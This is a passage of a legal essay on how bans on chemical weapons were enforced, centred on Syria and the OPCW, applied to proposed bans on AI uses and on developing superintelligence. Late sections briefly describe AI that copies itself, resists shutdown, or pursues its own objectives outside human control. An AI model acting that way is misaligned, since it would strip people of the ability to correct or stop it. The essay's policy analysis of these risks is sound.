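In February 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies and two managers of exporting chemicals to Syria and Lebanon without the required licences. The shipments included 168 tonnes of isopropanol, which has many civilian uses but is also an ingredient of sarin. The court fined the companies and gave the managers suspended prison sentences of four and twelve months. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had made sarin with the chemicals, or that the managers expected anyone to. For that reason,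 such cases are much easier to win than van Anraat's and bring lighter punishments.

Members of the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo built a plant to make sarin in bulk, then released the gas on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. Japan had no specific law against making sarin at the time, so prosecutors charged the construction of the plant as preparation for murder. A Tokyo court convicted the sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, of that charge and of murder, and sentenced him to death in 2004.

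### How far the verdicts relied on custom

| Trial | Conduct before the court | Law that defined the crime | What custom contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B, 1946 | Supplying gas to kill prisoners | British royal warrant for trying breaches of the laws of war | Protection of civilians, not a rule on chemical weapons |
| Khabarovsk, 1949 | Preparing and using germ weapons, and experiments on prisoners | Soviet decree of 1943 | Nothing the verdict depended on |
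| Hippenstiel-Imhausen, 1990 | Helping to build a gas factory | German export and tax law | Nothing |
| Basson, 2002 (acquitted) | Alleged murders, fraud and drug dealing | South African criminal law | Nothing at trial |
| Asahara, 2004 | Making and releasing sarin | Japanese criminal law | Nothing |
| Van Anraat, 2005–2009 | Supplying a precursor for gas attacks | Dutch statute on the laws and customs of war | The ban on using mustard gas |
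| Anfal, 2007, and Halabja, 2010 | Attacks on Kurds, some with gas | The Iraqi tribunal's statute | An answer to the charge of retroactive law |
| Antwerp, 2019 | Exporting chemicals without licences | Belgian customs and export law | Nothing |

Custom played a part in four of these nine cases, and only van Anraat's clearly depended on a rule about chemical weapons. Even there, the judges needed a Dutch statute to punish him, and no court in the table convicted anyone on custom alone.

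This is weak evidence against the customary ban on use. Criminal courts in many countries can punish an act only if a statute makes it a crime, so judges often have no reason to discuss custom even when they think it forbids the act. Few people have stood trial, because the governments that used these weapons mostly protected the officials who ordered their use. When judges have had to consider the question, as in The Hague and Strasbourg, they have found that the ban exists. The Court of Cassation did not dispute the Paris judges' view that the ban is a peremptory norm, since its decision did not depend on that question.

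There have been no comparable trials for possession. The courts that punished manufacture or supply without proof of an attack applied national export and tax rules, and none had to decide whether the receiving state was allowed to have the weapon. The Khabarovsk trial comes closest to an exception, but its judges applied a Soviet decree.

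## Enforcing the ban on use in Syria

Most criminal cases over Syria's chemical attacks began years after the attacks, and no court is known to have convicted anyone for them. While Bashar al-Assad was in power, other governments instead disarmed Syria, set up teams to name the attackers, imposed sanctions and fired missiles. The possession ban began to bind Syria only after its forces had broken the use ban, so the two bans can be examined separately.

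### Three dates in 2013

In early August 2013, two years into its civil war, Syria had a large chemical arsenal and had not joined the CWC. A foreign ministry spokesman had said in July 2012 that Syria would use these weapons only against foreign attackers. No treaty banned Syria from possessing them, and the Security Council had not ordered it to give them up. The evidence suggests that customary law does not ban possession either, in which case Syria's arsenal was lawful.

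On 21 August, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). United Nations investigators found sarin in 85 per cent of the blood samples they took, The Media Line reports. Storing the rockets had probably broken no rule, but firing them broke the customary ban on use and the separate rules that protect civilians. The Geneva Protocol, which Syria had joined in 1968, probably did not apply because the conflict was a civil war.

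When Syria joined the CWC, it promised to apply the treaty provisionally until it entered into force for Syria a month later, on 14 October. Before then, the Security Council also banned Syria from possessing chemical weapons, in resolution 2118 on 27 September. Once the CWC was in force, keeping a hidden sarin bomb violated the treaty even if nobody ever dropped it.

| Date in 2013 | Keeping sarin | Using sarin in the civil war |
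|---|---|---|
| Before 21 August | Probably lawful | Unlawful under custom |
| 21 August | Probably lawful | Unlawful under custom |
| From 27 September | Unlawful under resolution 2118 | Unlawful under custom and resolution 2118 |
| From 14 October | Unlawful under resolution 2118 and the CWC, except for declared stocks awaiting destruction | Unlawful under custom, resolution 2118 and the CWC |

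In resolution 2118, the Council condemned the Ghouta attack as a violation of international law but did not name the rule. All fifteen members voted for the resolution, including Russia, which blamed the rebels for the attack. The CWC did not yet bind Syria when the attack took place on 21 August, so the members must have had some other law in mind. This could have been the Geneva Protocol, which they mentioned in the preamble. Even so, the vote is better evidence of a customary ban in civil wars than the Council's 1988 resolutions on Iraq, because this time the Council was plainly discussing a civil war.

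### Resolution 2118 and the declared stockpile

Syria gave up its declared weapons under a threat of force. After the Ghouta attack, President Barack Obama prepared to bomb Syria, then asked Congress for approval. British members of parliament voted on 29 August against taking part. On 9 September the American secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons, and Russia took up the idea. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, Syria joined the CWC under pressure from the United States and Russia to avoid airstrikes. The threat that led to this, the most successful step against Syria's arsenal, was probably unlawful, because the UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it.

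The Security Council then decided that Syria must not use, develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer chemical weapons. It used softer wording for the rebels, saying that no party in Syria "should" do these things. After Assad's fall, the British diplomat True nevertheless treated this wording as a prohibition on all parties in *OPCW 66th Meeting of the Executive Council*. The Security Council also decided to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if Syria disobeyed or anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. But any particular measure needed another vote, which Russia could veto.

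Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Foreign ships had carried them out of the country by June 2014. The American ship *Cape Ray* neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and other countries destroyed the rest. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria gave up these stocks during a war, within a year of the first demand, while the United States and Russia took more than two decades after signing the CWC to destroy theirs.

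The inspectors' main weakness was that they started from what Syria chose to declare. From 2014 onwards they recorded 26 gaps and inconsistencies in its declaration, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven. The CWC has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which lets any party demand a short-notice search anywhere in another party's territory. No party requested one in Syria. A search that found nothing could have made Assad look innocent, and the inspectors would have had to cross a battlefield.

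Disarmament also could not remove chlorine, which Syria needed to treat water. Any air force with helicopters and industrial cylinders could turn the chlorine back into a weapon within days.

### Naming the attackers

The investigators who confirmed the use of sarin at Ghouta had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. In August 2015 the Council voted unanimously to set up a team with the OPCW, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team held Syrian government forces responsible for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent.

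Russia vetoed a renewal of the team's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the team reported on Khan Shaykhun. It cast two more vetoes on 16 and 17 November, the second against a draft that would have extended the mandate by only 30 days. The mandate then ran out.

Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples and witnesses from areas that Assad's enemies controlled. This was a real weakness in the evidence, although the investigators had stayed away because the town was too dangerous. Russia wanted the team to continue with different methods, but a draft proposing this won only four votes. Russia also vetoed even a short extension, which ended the investigation.

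At a special session in June 2018, CWC members then voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. This created a team that no veto could block. Opponents argued that the treaty gave the OPCW no such power and that only the Security Council could assign blame. The majority relied on the members' general authority to promote the treaty's purpose. That is a broad reading, but the CWC would be hard to enforce if its members could establish that somebody had used sarin but could not investigate who was responsible.

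As Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, explains, the new Investigation and Identification Team takes up cases in which another OPCW mission has already established that someone used a toxic chemical. By January 2026 it had issued five reports covering seven attacks:

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Three attacks on Ltamenah, March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
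| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

The team's standard is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the proof a criminal court requires. In the latest case, The Brussels Times reports, the team concluded that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder that injured 35 people whom investigators could name and affected dozens more. It reached this conclusion more than nine years after the attack, when Assad was in Moscow. According to Arab News' *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack*, this was the first of the team's investigations in which Syria cooperated.

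The Assad government denied every charge. In January 2026, Russia still maintained that the OPCW had fabricated evidence and used "mock witnesses", according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Later discoveries in Syria have made that claim much harder to believe about the sarin attacks.

### Sanctions and the loss of voting rights

The joint team's findings should have led to the Chapter VII measures the Council had promised in resolution 2118. In February 2017, Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions on Syrian commanders, officials and companies connected with chemical weapons, but Russia and China vetoed them.

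National governments and the European Union therefore drew up their own sanctions lists. In April 2017, after the Khan Shaykhun attack, the United States froze any American assets of 271 employees of the Scientific Studies and Research Center, the Syrian agency that developed the weapons. The EU imposed sanctions on Syrian officers and scientists. These sanctions applied to people whom no court could arrest, but they probably had little effect on a military chemist with no foreign bank account and no plans to travel.

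The OPCW could act against Syria as a state. In July 2020 its Executive Council of 41 member states reasoned that the Ltamenah attacks established "by direct implication" that Syria had not declared and destroyed all its weapons, as HSToday reported. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes slightly more broadly that Syria had either hidden some sarin in 2013 or made more since. Either would have broken the CWC, and the attacks revealed a stock that inspectors had failed to find.

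The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons it used at Ltamenah, declare everything it still had, and resolve the questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021 the CWC's members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office in the OPCW. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. No member state had received such a penalty before, according to Newsday.

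According to TASS, a Syrian diplomat told the conference that the decision to suspend Syria rested on fabricated conclusions and would encourage terrorists. She did not argue that Syria was entitled to use sarin. The penalty was mild, since Syria had been outvoted anyway and could still attend meetings. Syria also remained bound by every duty in the treaty. This mattered because expulsion would have ended the inspectors' right to enter the country. Only 45 per cent of the OPCW's 193 members voted for the suspension, which suggests that many governments did not want to take sides even on repeated gas attacks.

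### The missile strikes of 2017 and 2018

On 7 April 2017, three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat air base, saying that the aircraft that carried out the attack had taken off from there. On 14 April 2018, a week after the attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites they linked to chemical weapons: a research centre at Barzah, in Damascus, and a store and a bunker near Homs. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah the previous November and reported nothing inconsistent with the treaty.

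The three governments gave different reasons:

- President Donald Trump said in 2017 that preventing and deterring the use and spread of chemical weapons was a vital American security interest. This is a reason of policy, and his government did not tie it to any recognised exception to the ban on force.
- France referred in 2018 to Syria's violations of the CWC and resolution 2118.
- Britain offered the only full legal argument, that a state may use force to relieve extreme humanitarian suffering if the evidence is convincing, no practicable alternative exists, and the force is necessary and proportionate.

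The UN Charter's ban on force has two accepted exceptions: self-defence against an armed attack and authorisation by the Security Council. Syria had not attacked any of the three states, and the Council had not authorised the strikes, since in resolution 2118 it had said only that it would act later. When a state breaches the ban on using gas, that does not by itself entitle others to bomb it, much as the French judges held that the breach did not remove Assad's immunity. The strikes also looked like armed reprisals, which most lawyers consider unlawful.

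Britain's argument depends on a right of humanitarian intervention that few states accept. In 2000 the Group of 77, then an alliance of more than 130 developing countries, rejected this right as having no basis in the UN Charter. The argument also fitted the facts poorly, because conventional weapons killed far more Syrians than gas did, and one night of missile strikes on three buildings could do little to relieve suffering on that scale. Its best defence is that Russia's vetoes had blocked lawful authorisation by the Security Council and that a government which had gassed civilians was likely to do it again.

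On the day of the 2018 strikes, Russia asked the Security Council to condemn them as a violation of the Charter. Only China and Bolivia voted with Russia, while eight members voted against and four abstained. The vote showed considerable sympathy for the strikes, but governments can refuse to condemn an act without considering it lawful. Most governments that supported the strikes condemned the use of gas as wicked and avoided Britain's legal theory.

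The first strike did not stop the attacks. The OPCW's team attributed later chlorine attacks at Saraqib and Douma to the Syrian air force. The second strike may have worked better, since the team has attributed no attack after April 2018 to Assad's forces. But the government had retaken Ghouta by then and was winning the war, so it had less reason to use gas. The team is also still investigating.

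### What inspectors found after Assad fell

After Assad fled in December 2024, Israel quickly bombed weapons sites in Syria, including what its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, called "residual chemical weapons capabilities", to stop radicals from seizing them. Self-defence is even harder to argue here than in 2018, because nobody was about to fire these stored weapons at Israel. The strikes may also have destroyed evidence. Syria's ambassador to the United Nations complained that Israeli attacks had delayed inspections and endangered the teams, but Defence24 cautions that nobody has independently confirmed the extent of this.

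The new government opened sites and records to the OPCW, whose inspectors began visiting in March 2025. They found traces of two chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders near Aleppo disappeared before the inspectors could examine them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The inspectors had to leave Syria on 17 March 2026, after war broke out between Iran and both the United States and Israel, but returned that spring.

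In May 2026 a team searching undeclared sites on the northern coast and in central Syria found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. The Media Line reports that Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah and 25 ground-launched munitions like those used at Ghouta. Searchers also found sarin ingredients and hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces used in making sarin, according to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026).

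These finds support the earlier conclusions about sarin. Investigators had identified the types of munition from fragments and witnesses, but Syria and Russia called the evidence false. Inspectors have now found similar munitions in the Syrian military's hidden stores. Syria's new leaders fought Assad and have an interest in blaming him, but the OPCW's own team also found munitions. The discoveries add little to the chlorine cases, because chlorine cylinders look much the same wherever they are found.

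In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its supervision since 2014. All 42 were empty, but the CWC also counts unfilled munitions as chemical weapons.

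Syria regained its rights on 9 July, by consensus, although it had not met the conditions set in 2020. CWC members had prepared for this the previous November by allowing the Executive Council to decide on the basis of progress. Abdulghany regards this as a special arrangement for Syria's circumstances. The leniency is defensible because the people who had hidden the weapons were gone and their successors were handing over the records. The decision would be a bad precedent for a government that had only promised to change.

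Nineteen of the 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open at the end of June, and the OPCW believes they may involve large quantities of agents and munitions. It has information that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 declared ones may have been involved in the programme. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in Arabic that OPCW inspectors found what was probably more equipment for making or using the weapons in early November. Syria's envoy, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that the OPCW has warned it may cut back its visits to Syria because members, particularly the United States, have paid late.

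### Whether the ban was enforced

On the more favourable reading, other states enforced the ban on use, though imperfectly. Syria had kept its arsenal for decades without any order to give it up, but 37 days after the attack on Ghouta, the Security Council unanimously ordered it to disarm. Syria lost its declared stockpile, its voting rights at the OPCW and some of its air defences and military buildings. It never again carried out an attack on the scale of Ghouta, and most of the later attacks that investigators confirmed involved chlorine, which kills far fewer people than sarin.

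On the other reading, Syria's record shows that the ban was weak. The two teams attributed ten attacks to Syrian government forces, all after Syria had joined the CWC. Assad's forces used sarin again in 2017, even though an American president had earlier prepared to bomb them for using it. Russia stopped the Council from imposing the sanctions it had threatened. The three governments that launched missile strikes acted outside the Charter, and Assad lost power because rebels overran his army, not because he had used gas.

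The critics are right that a rule gives people little protection if their government can break it ten times while an ally blocks the agreed penalties. But the ban kept its legal force despite weak enforcement. Syria and Russia disputed who had carried out the attacks, and neither claimed that a government may gas rebels. Their denials confirm the ban in the way the ICJ described in *Nicaragua*. Denials made after October 2013, however, are better evidence of the CWC's force than of custom, because Syria was then a party to the treaty.

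The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* warns that the norm against chemical weapons will erode if violations go unchallenged. The British government was mainly concerned about Russia, but also about reports from Sudan. Syria partly supports the warning, since Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons for years after the joint team first named them in 2016. But other governments did challenge those attacks, and the harder problem was that their challenges harmed Assad less than he expected to gain by using gas.

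The possession ban had a different weakness, because inspectors could not find weapons that the Syrian government was hiding. They could destroy what Syria declared, but they knew by 2014 that the declaration was incomplete. The May 2026 munitions stayed hidden through more than a decade of inspections and were found only after the government changed. Even a small hidden stock was dangerous, since the Khan Shaykhun attack took only one bomb.

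Syria came under the possession ban because it had used chemical weapons. If Assad's forces had never used sarin, Syria could probably have stayed outside the CWC and kept its arsenal.

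## What this implies for bans on using AI

No rule of customary law yet forbids a particular use of artificial intelligence (AI) by name. If one forms, it will probably ban that use without banning possession of the AI system, just as the law in early August 2013 allowed Syria to possess sarin but not to use it.

States would probably accept a ban on a particular use of AI more readily than limits on the technology, because they would give up less. Under a ban on letting weapons choose human targets, a state could keep its drones, its image-recognition software and the computers that run it. It could still use them for reconnaissance and supply, and could respond if an enemy broke the rule. But a commander might break the rule just by changing a setting, so rivals may not trust each other's promises.

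Customary law also already covers some uses of AI, because the general rules on attacks apply whatever technology an army uses. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons are subject to the rules of distinction and proportionality, and to a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. An army that released a swarm of drones over a town would break the law today if the drones could not tell soldiers from civilians. Spraying sarin from a drone would break the ban on using chemical weapons even if software had chosen the target.

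Even Russia, the chief opponent of new rules, described humanitarian law as fully applicable to weapons that use AI at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Governments once extended the old ban on poison to gas, and they could similarly read a duty of human control into the existing rules on attacks.

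### Why AI is harder to ban than gas

Sarin leaves traces in blood and soil, but a drone that picked its own target leaves the same wreckage as one steered by a pilot. According to Anews, public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in an attack. The best evidence is in software logs and orders, which the attacker holds. In the earlier model of detection, a state obeyed a ban only if the chance of a penalty was above 0.25. If investigators had a 0.1 chance of proving that no human chose the target, the state would break the ban even if the attack itself was public.

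Defining the forbidden use is also hard when software has many purposes. One program may summarise intercepted calls, rank suspects and propose a strike for an officer to approve. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person marked by a system called Lavender before approving an attack in Gaza. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts checked targets independently. If the report is right, a human approved every strike, but whether he controlled it is debatable. A ban on all AI-assisted targeting would avoid this question, but it would also forbid software that warns a commander about a nearby school.

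Armies want autonomous weapons for reasons besides countering an enemy's autonomous weapons. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish the attack alone doesn't need the link. That is useful whether or not the enemy has such drones. In this respect autonomous weapons are more like mines than like gas, which the major powers valued mainly for answering an enemy's gas. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war, and Mahan made a similar argument for gas in 1899. Other governments banned gas shells anyway, but gas was still used in the First World War. They agreed on the broader ban of 1925 only after they had seen what gas did.

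### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty that also produced the protocol on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and a remotely piloted drone does not qualify if its operator decides on targets and force.

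A group of government experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report contains elements of a possible instrument but leaves open whether that instrument would be binding. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but complains that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version omits references to design and development, ethics, and whether a system is predictable and explainable.

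Removing design and development moved the text closer to a rule on use alone. It still covers more than use, since the experts' chairman, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that the measures for reducing risk apply at various stages of a weapon's life. But states that could agree on little evidently found it easier to discuss how armies use these weapons than how engineers make them.

When the CCW's review conference considered the report, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says the proposal failed early on 21 November 2026, after an all-night session. The parties instead agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years. The experts will also recommend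 whether it should be binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) describes this outcome as an agreement to open formal negotiations, while Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that states failed to agree on launching them. The disagreement is mostly about the word "elaborate", which commits governments to draft something, but they could finish in 2028 with a nonbinding political declaration.

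### Whether a custom on autonomous weapons is forming

State practice does not support a broad ban. Since about 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which in its automatic mode detects an incoming missile and fires without a sailor's approval. Many navies have bought it, and other governments have not called it illegal. A narrower ban, on weapons that select people as targets, would conflict with less state practice, but the record there is also doubtful. Activists say that armies have already used drones that strike independently in some conflicts, though not widely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

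Some armies set their own limits on autonomous weapons. Since 2012 the Pentagon has required these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But this is a policy that the Pentagon can change, and it does not require a person to approve each attack. The United States also limited its use of mines as a matter of policy, and then relaxed those limits.

The UN General Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons are weaker evidence of *opinio juris* than the vote counts suggest, because a government that asks for a new rule usually implies that none exists yet. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on these weapons, with 3 against and 15 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states supported a new one in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Red Cross describes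 the latest resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. In 1969, by contrast, the Assembly declared that existing law forbade chemical and biological warfare.

The states most concerned are also the most resistant. The United States voted for the resolution of 2024 but against its successor in 2025, as did Russia and Israel. These governments have given different reasons for resisting:

- Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.
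- The United States wanted the experts to spend more time working out how existing humanitarian law applies.
- India asked for further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research.
- Turkey stated that the words "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard, according to another United Nations transcript. It also rejected the experts' report as a basis for a binding instrument.

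China was less negative and said it supported the continuous development of rules for new technologies, but it too wanted everyone to agree to the next step.

A state can oppose a treaty without objecting to a customary rule. Turkey came closest to objecting to such a rule, because it denied in advance that the agreed text could be evidence of a new one. If a customary rule formed anyway, a state that kept repeating such a statement could claim to be a persistent objector. More probably, the opposition will prevent a general rule from forming at all. In 1996 the ICJ found that continued reliance on nuclear deterrence was holding back a ban on nuclear weapons, and several of the powers that relied on it are among the states resisting here.

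A modest rule has better prospects. The parties could come to accept that an attacker must exercise enough human judgment to obey the existing law, which is close to what they agreed in September. Governments would then define what that duty requires by condemning particular strikes. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes a much broader rule, a ban on systems "designed or used to target humans directly", which would cover design as well as use. That rule would be clearer and would protect civilians better than a vague duty of judgment, but states would probably have to write it into a treaty.

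### Human control of nuclear launches

A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would require states to give up less. They could keep every missile and most of their software, and few leaders would want to let AI make that decision.

According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in a 2022 paper for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their commitment also required human involvement in actions critical to informing the decision. A president who decides within minutes based on a computer's warning has little real control, and the Lima statement does not address that problem.

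Later steps have been small. In December 2024 the US Congress declared it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action. In late 2025 the General Assembly called on nuclear powers to affirm that AI would not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. More than 100 states supported the resolution, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Either government may have objected to other parts of the text or to the Assembly discussing its command systems, so the votes do not show that either wants automatic launches.

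Matching statements like these are not yet customary law. Other states can see almost none of the practice behind them, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if an attack had killed its leaders. Former Soviet officers have said that a few men in a bunker would still have made the final decision, but foreign governments could not check this at the time. No state has launched a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 either, so other states have had no launches to accept or condemn.

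*Opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice, is also missing. Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not call it a legal duty or say what the law requires of Pakistan or North Korea. Leaders have an obvious interest in keeping that decision themselves, so under *Lotus* their restraint is weak evidence of a legal rule. Objection is the least serious obstacle, since no nuclear power is known to have claimed a right to let software order a launch.

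The nuclear powers could supply the missing evidence fairly easily by declaring that any state that delegated a launch to AI would violate international law. The Baxter paradox would not weaken that declaration, because no treaty on the subject exists. Each government could also bind itself by a public promise, as France did when it said it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. A new customary rule would bind more states than such a promise, but other states could not verify compliance with either without access to the command systems.

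### The call for AI red lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI should never cross. The call does not commit its signatories to a particular list, but its organisers' examples include both bans on use and bans on development.

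| Example of a red line | Kind of ban | What a state could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving nuclear launches or critical command decisions to AI | Use | Its missiles, and AI for other military work |
| Killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control | Use and deployment | The weapons, under human control |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | The same software for other purposes |
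| AI that poses as a human | Use and deployment | Chatbots that disclose what they are |
| Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack vital infrastructure | Release | The agents, in a secure facility |
| AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction | Deployment | The system, if nobody deploys it |
| AI that copies or greatly improves itself without human permission | Development and deployment | Only systems whose self-copying or improvement humans authorise |
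| AI that humans cannot shut down immediately if they lose control | Development | Only systems that humans can shut down |

The last two would limit what states and companies may build, so they face the same difficulty as a ban on possession. The release and deployment bans fall between a ban on use and a ban on possession. A laboratory could obey them while keeping a dangerous system on its own computers, much as a state could obey the Geneva Protocol while keeping a stockpile of chemical weapons.

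States would resist even some pure use bans more than others. UNESCO's members agreed in 2021 that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, yet many governments still use AI to watch their populations. Because of this practice, and because the UNESCO text is a recommendation, it is poor evidence of customary law despite its wide support. A ban on AI that poses as a human would mostly concern companies, and each state would have to enforce it through its own laws.

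The red line on weapons of mass destruction is already partly law. A state that used AI to plan a nerve gas attack would break the customary ban on using gas, and a CWC party that used it to design a new nerve agent for weapons would break the treaty. If Egypt, which has not joined the CWC, did the same design work, probably no specific rule would forbid it.

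## What this implies for bans on developing AI

A state that refused to join a ban on building some kind of AI would probably be free to build it, just as Egypt is probably free to stockpile sarin. No customary rule limits AI development, and none is likely to form while the leading states openly build larger systems. Supporters of a ban therefore need another way to bind or stop states that don't join. They need it more than the CWC's negotiators did, because they think one uncontrolled AI system could threaten everyone, whereas a sarin stockpile in one non-party mainly threatens its neighbours.

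### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Most proposals concern *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The best known is a one-sentence statement from October 2025, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the statement, later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

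Scher, Abecassis and colleagues went much further and drafted a whole treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI.

Two national bills followed in September 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one in the British parliament, based on the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by the campaign group ControlAI. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the other, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

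| Proposal | What it would forbid | How it would check | What it would do about other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025 | Developing superintelligence before its two conditions hold | Not specified | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above a fixed amount of computing; research that advances towards superintelligence | Chip registers, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers | Deny them AI chips and chipmaking machines; impose sanctions, then stronger measures |
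| ControlAI | Developing superintelligence deliberately or recklessly; automating AI research | Records of who uses large amounts of computing; inspections | Seek a worldwide ban with measures to induce them to join |
| Sanders and Casar | Developing or deploying superintelligence; advanced AI development until a new agency has set rules | Monitoring by the agency at every stage | Export controls and international agreements |

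The statement commits a government to very little. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* (2025).

The other drafters had to define superintelligence, which does not exist yet. The CWC defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, which works because people fill shells with sarin deliberately. Supporters of these bans fear that a company could build superintelligence without meaning to, so a definition based on purpose would miss the case that worries them most. ControlAI instead defines superintelligence by whether it could threaten national security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police.

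A definition based on capability is hard to apply before a system is trained, because nobody can confidently predict what the system will be able to do. Scher and colleagues concede this and limit computing power instead. Their treaty would ban training any system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. The limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

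### Whether a ban on use would come too late

A ban on use depends on someone deciding whether to use the weapon. A general who has sarin can obey the ban by leaving it in the bunker. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives outside human control. If that is right, these systems would be dangerous even if nobody ordered their use, and a ban on use would apply too late to prevent the harm.

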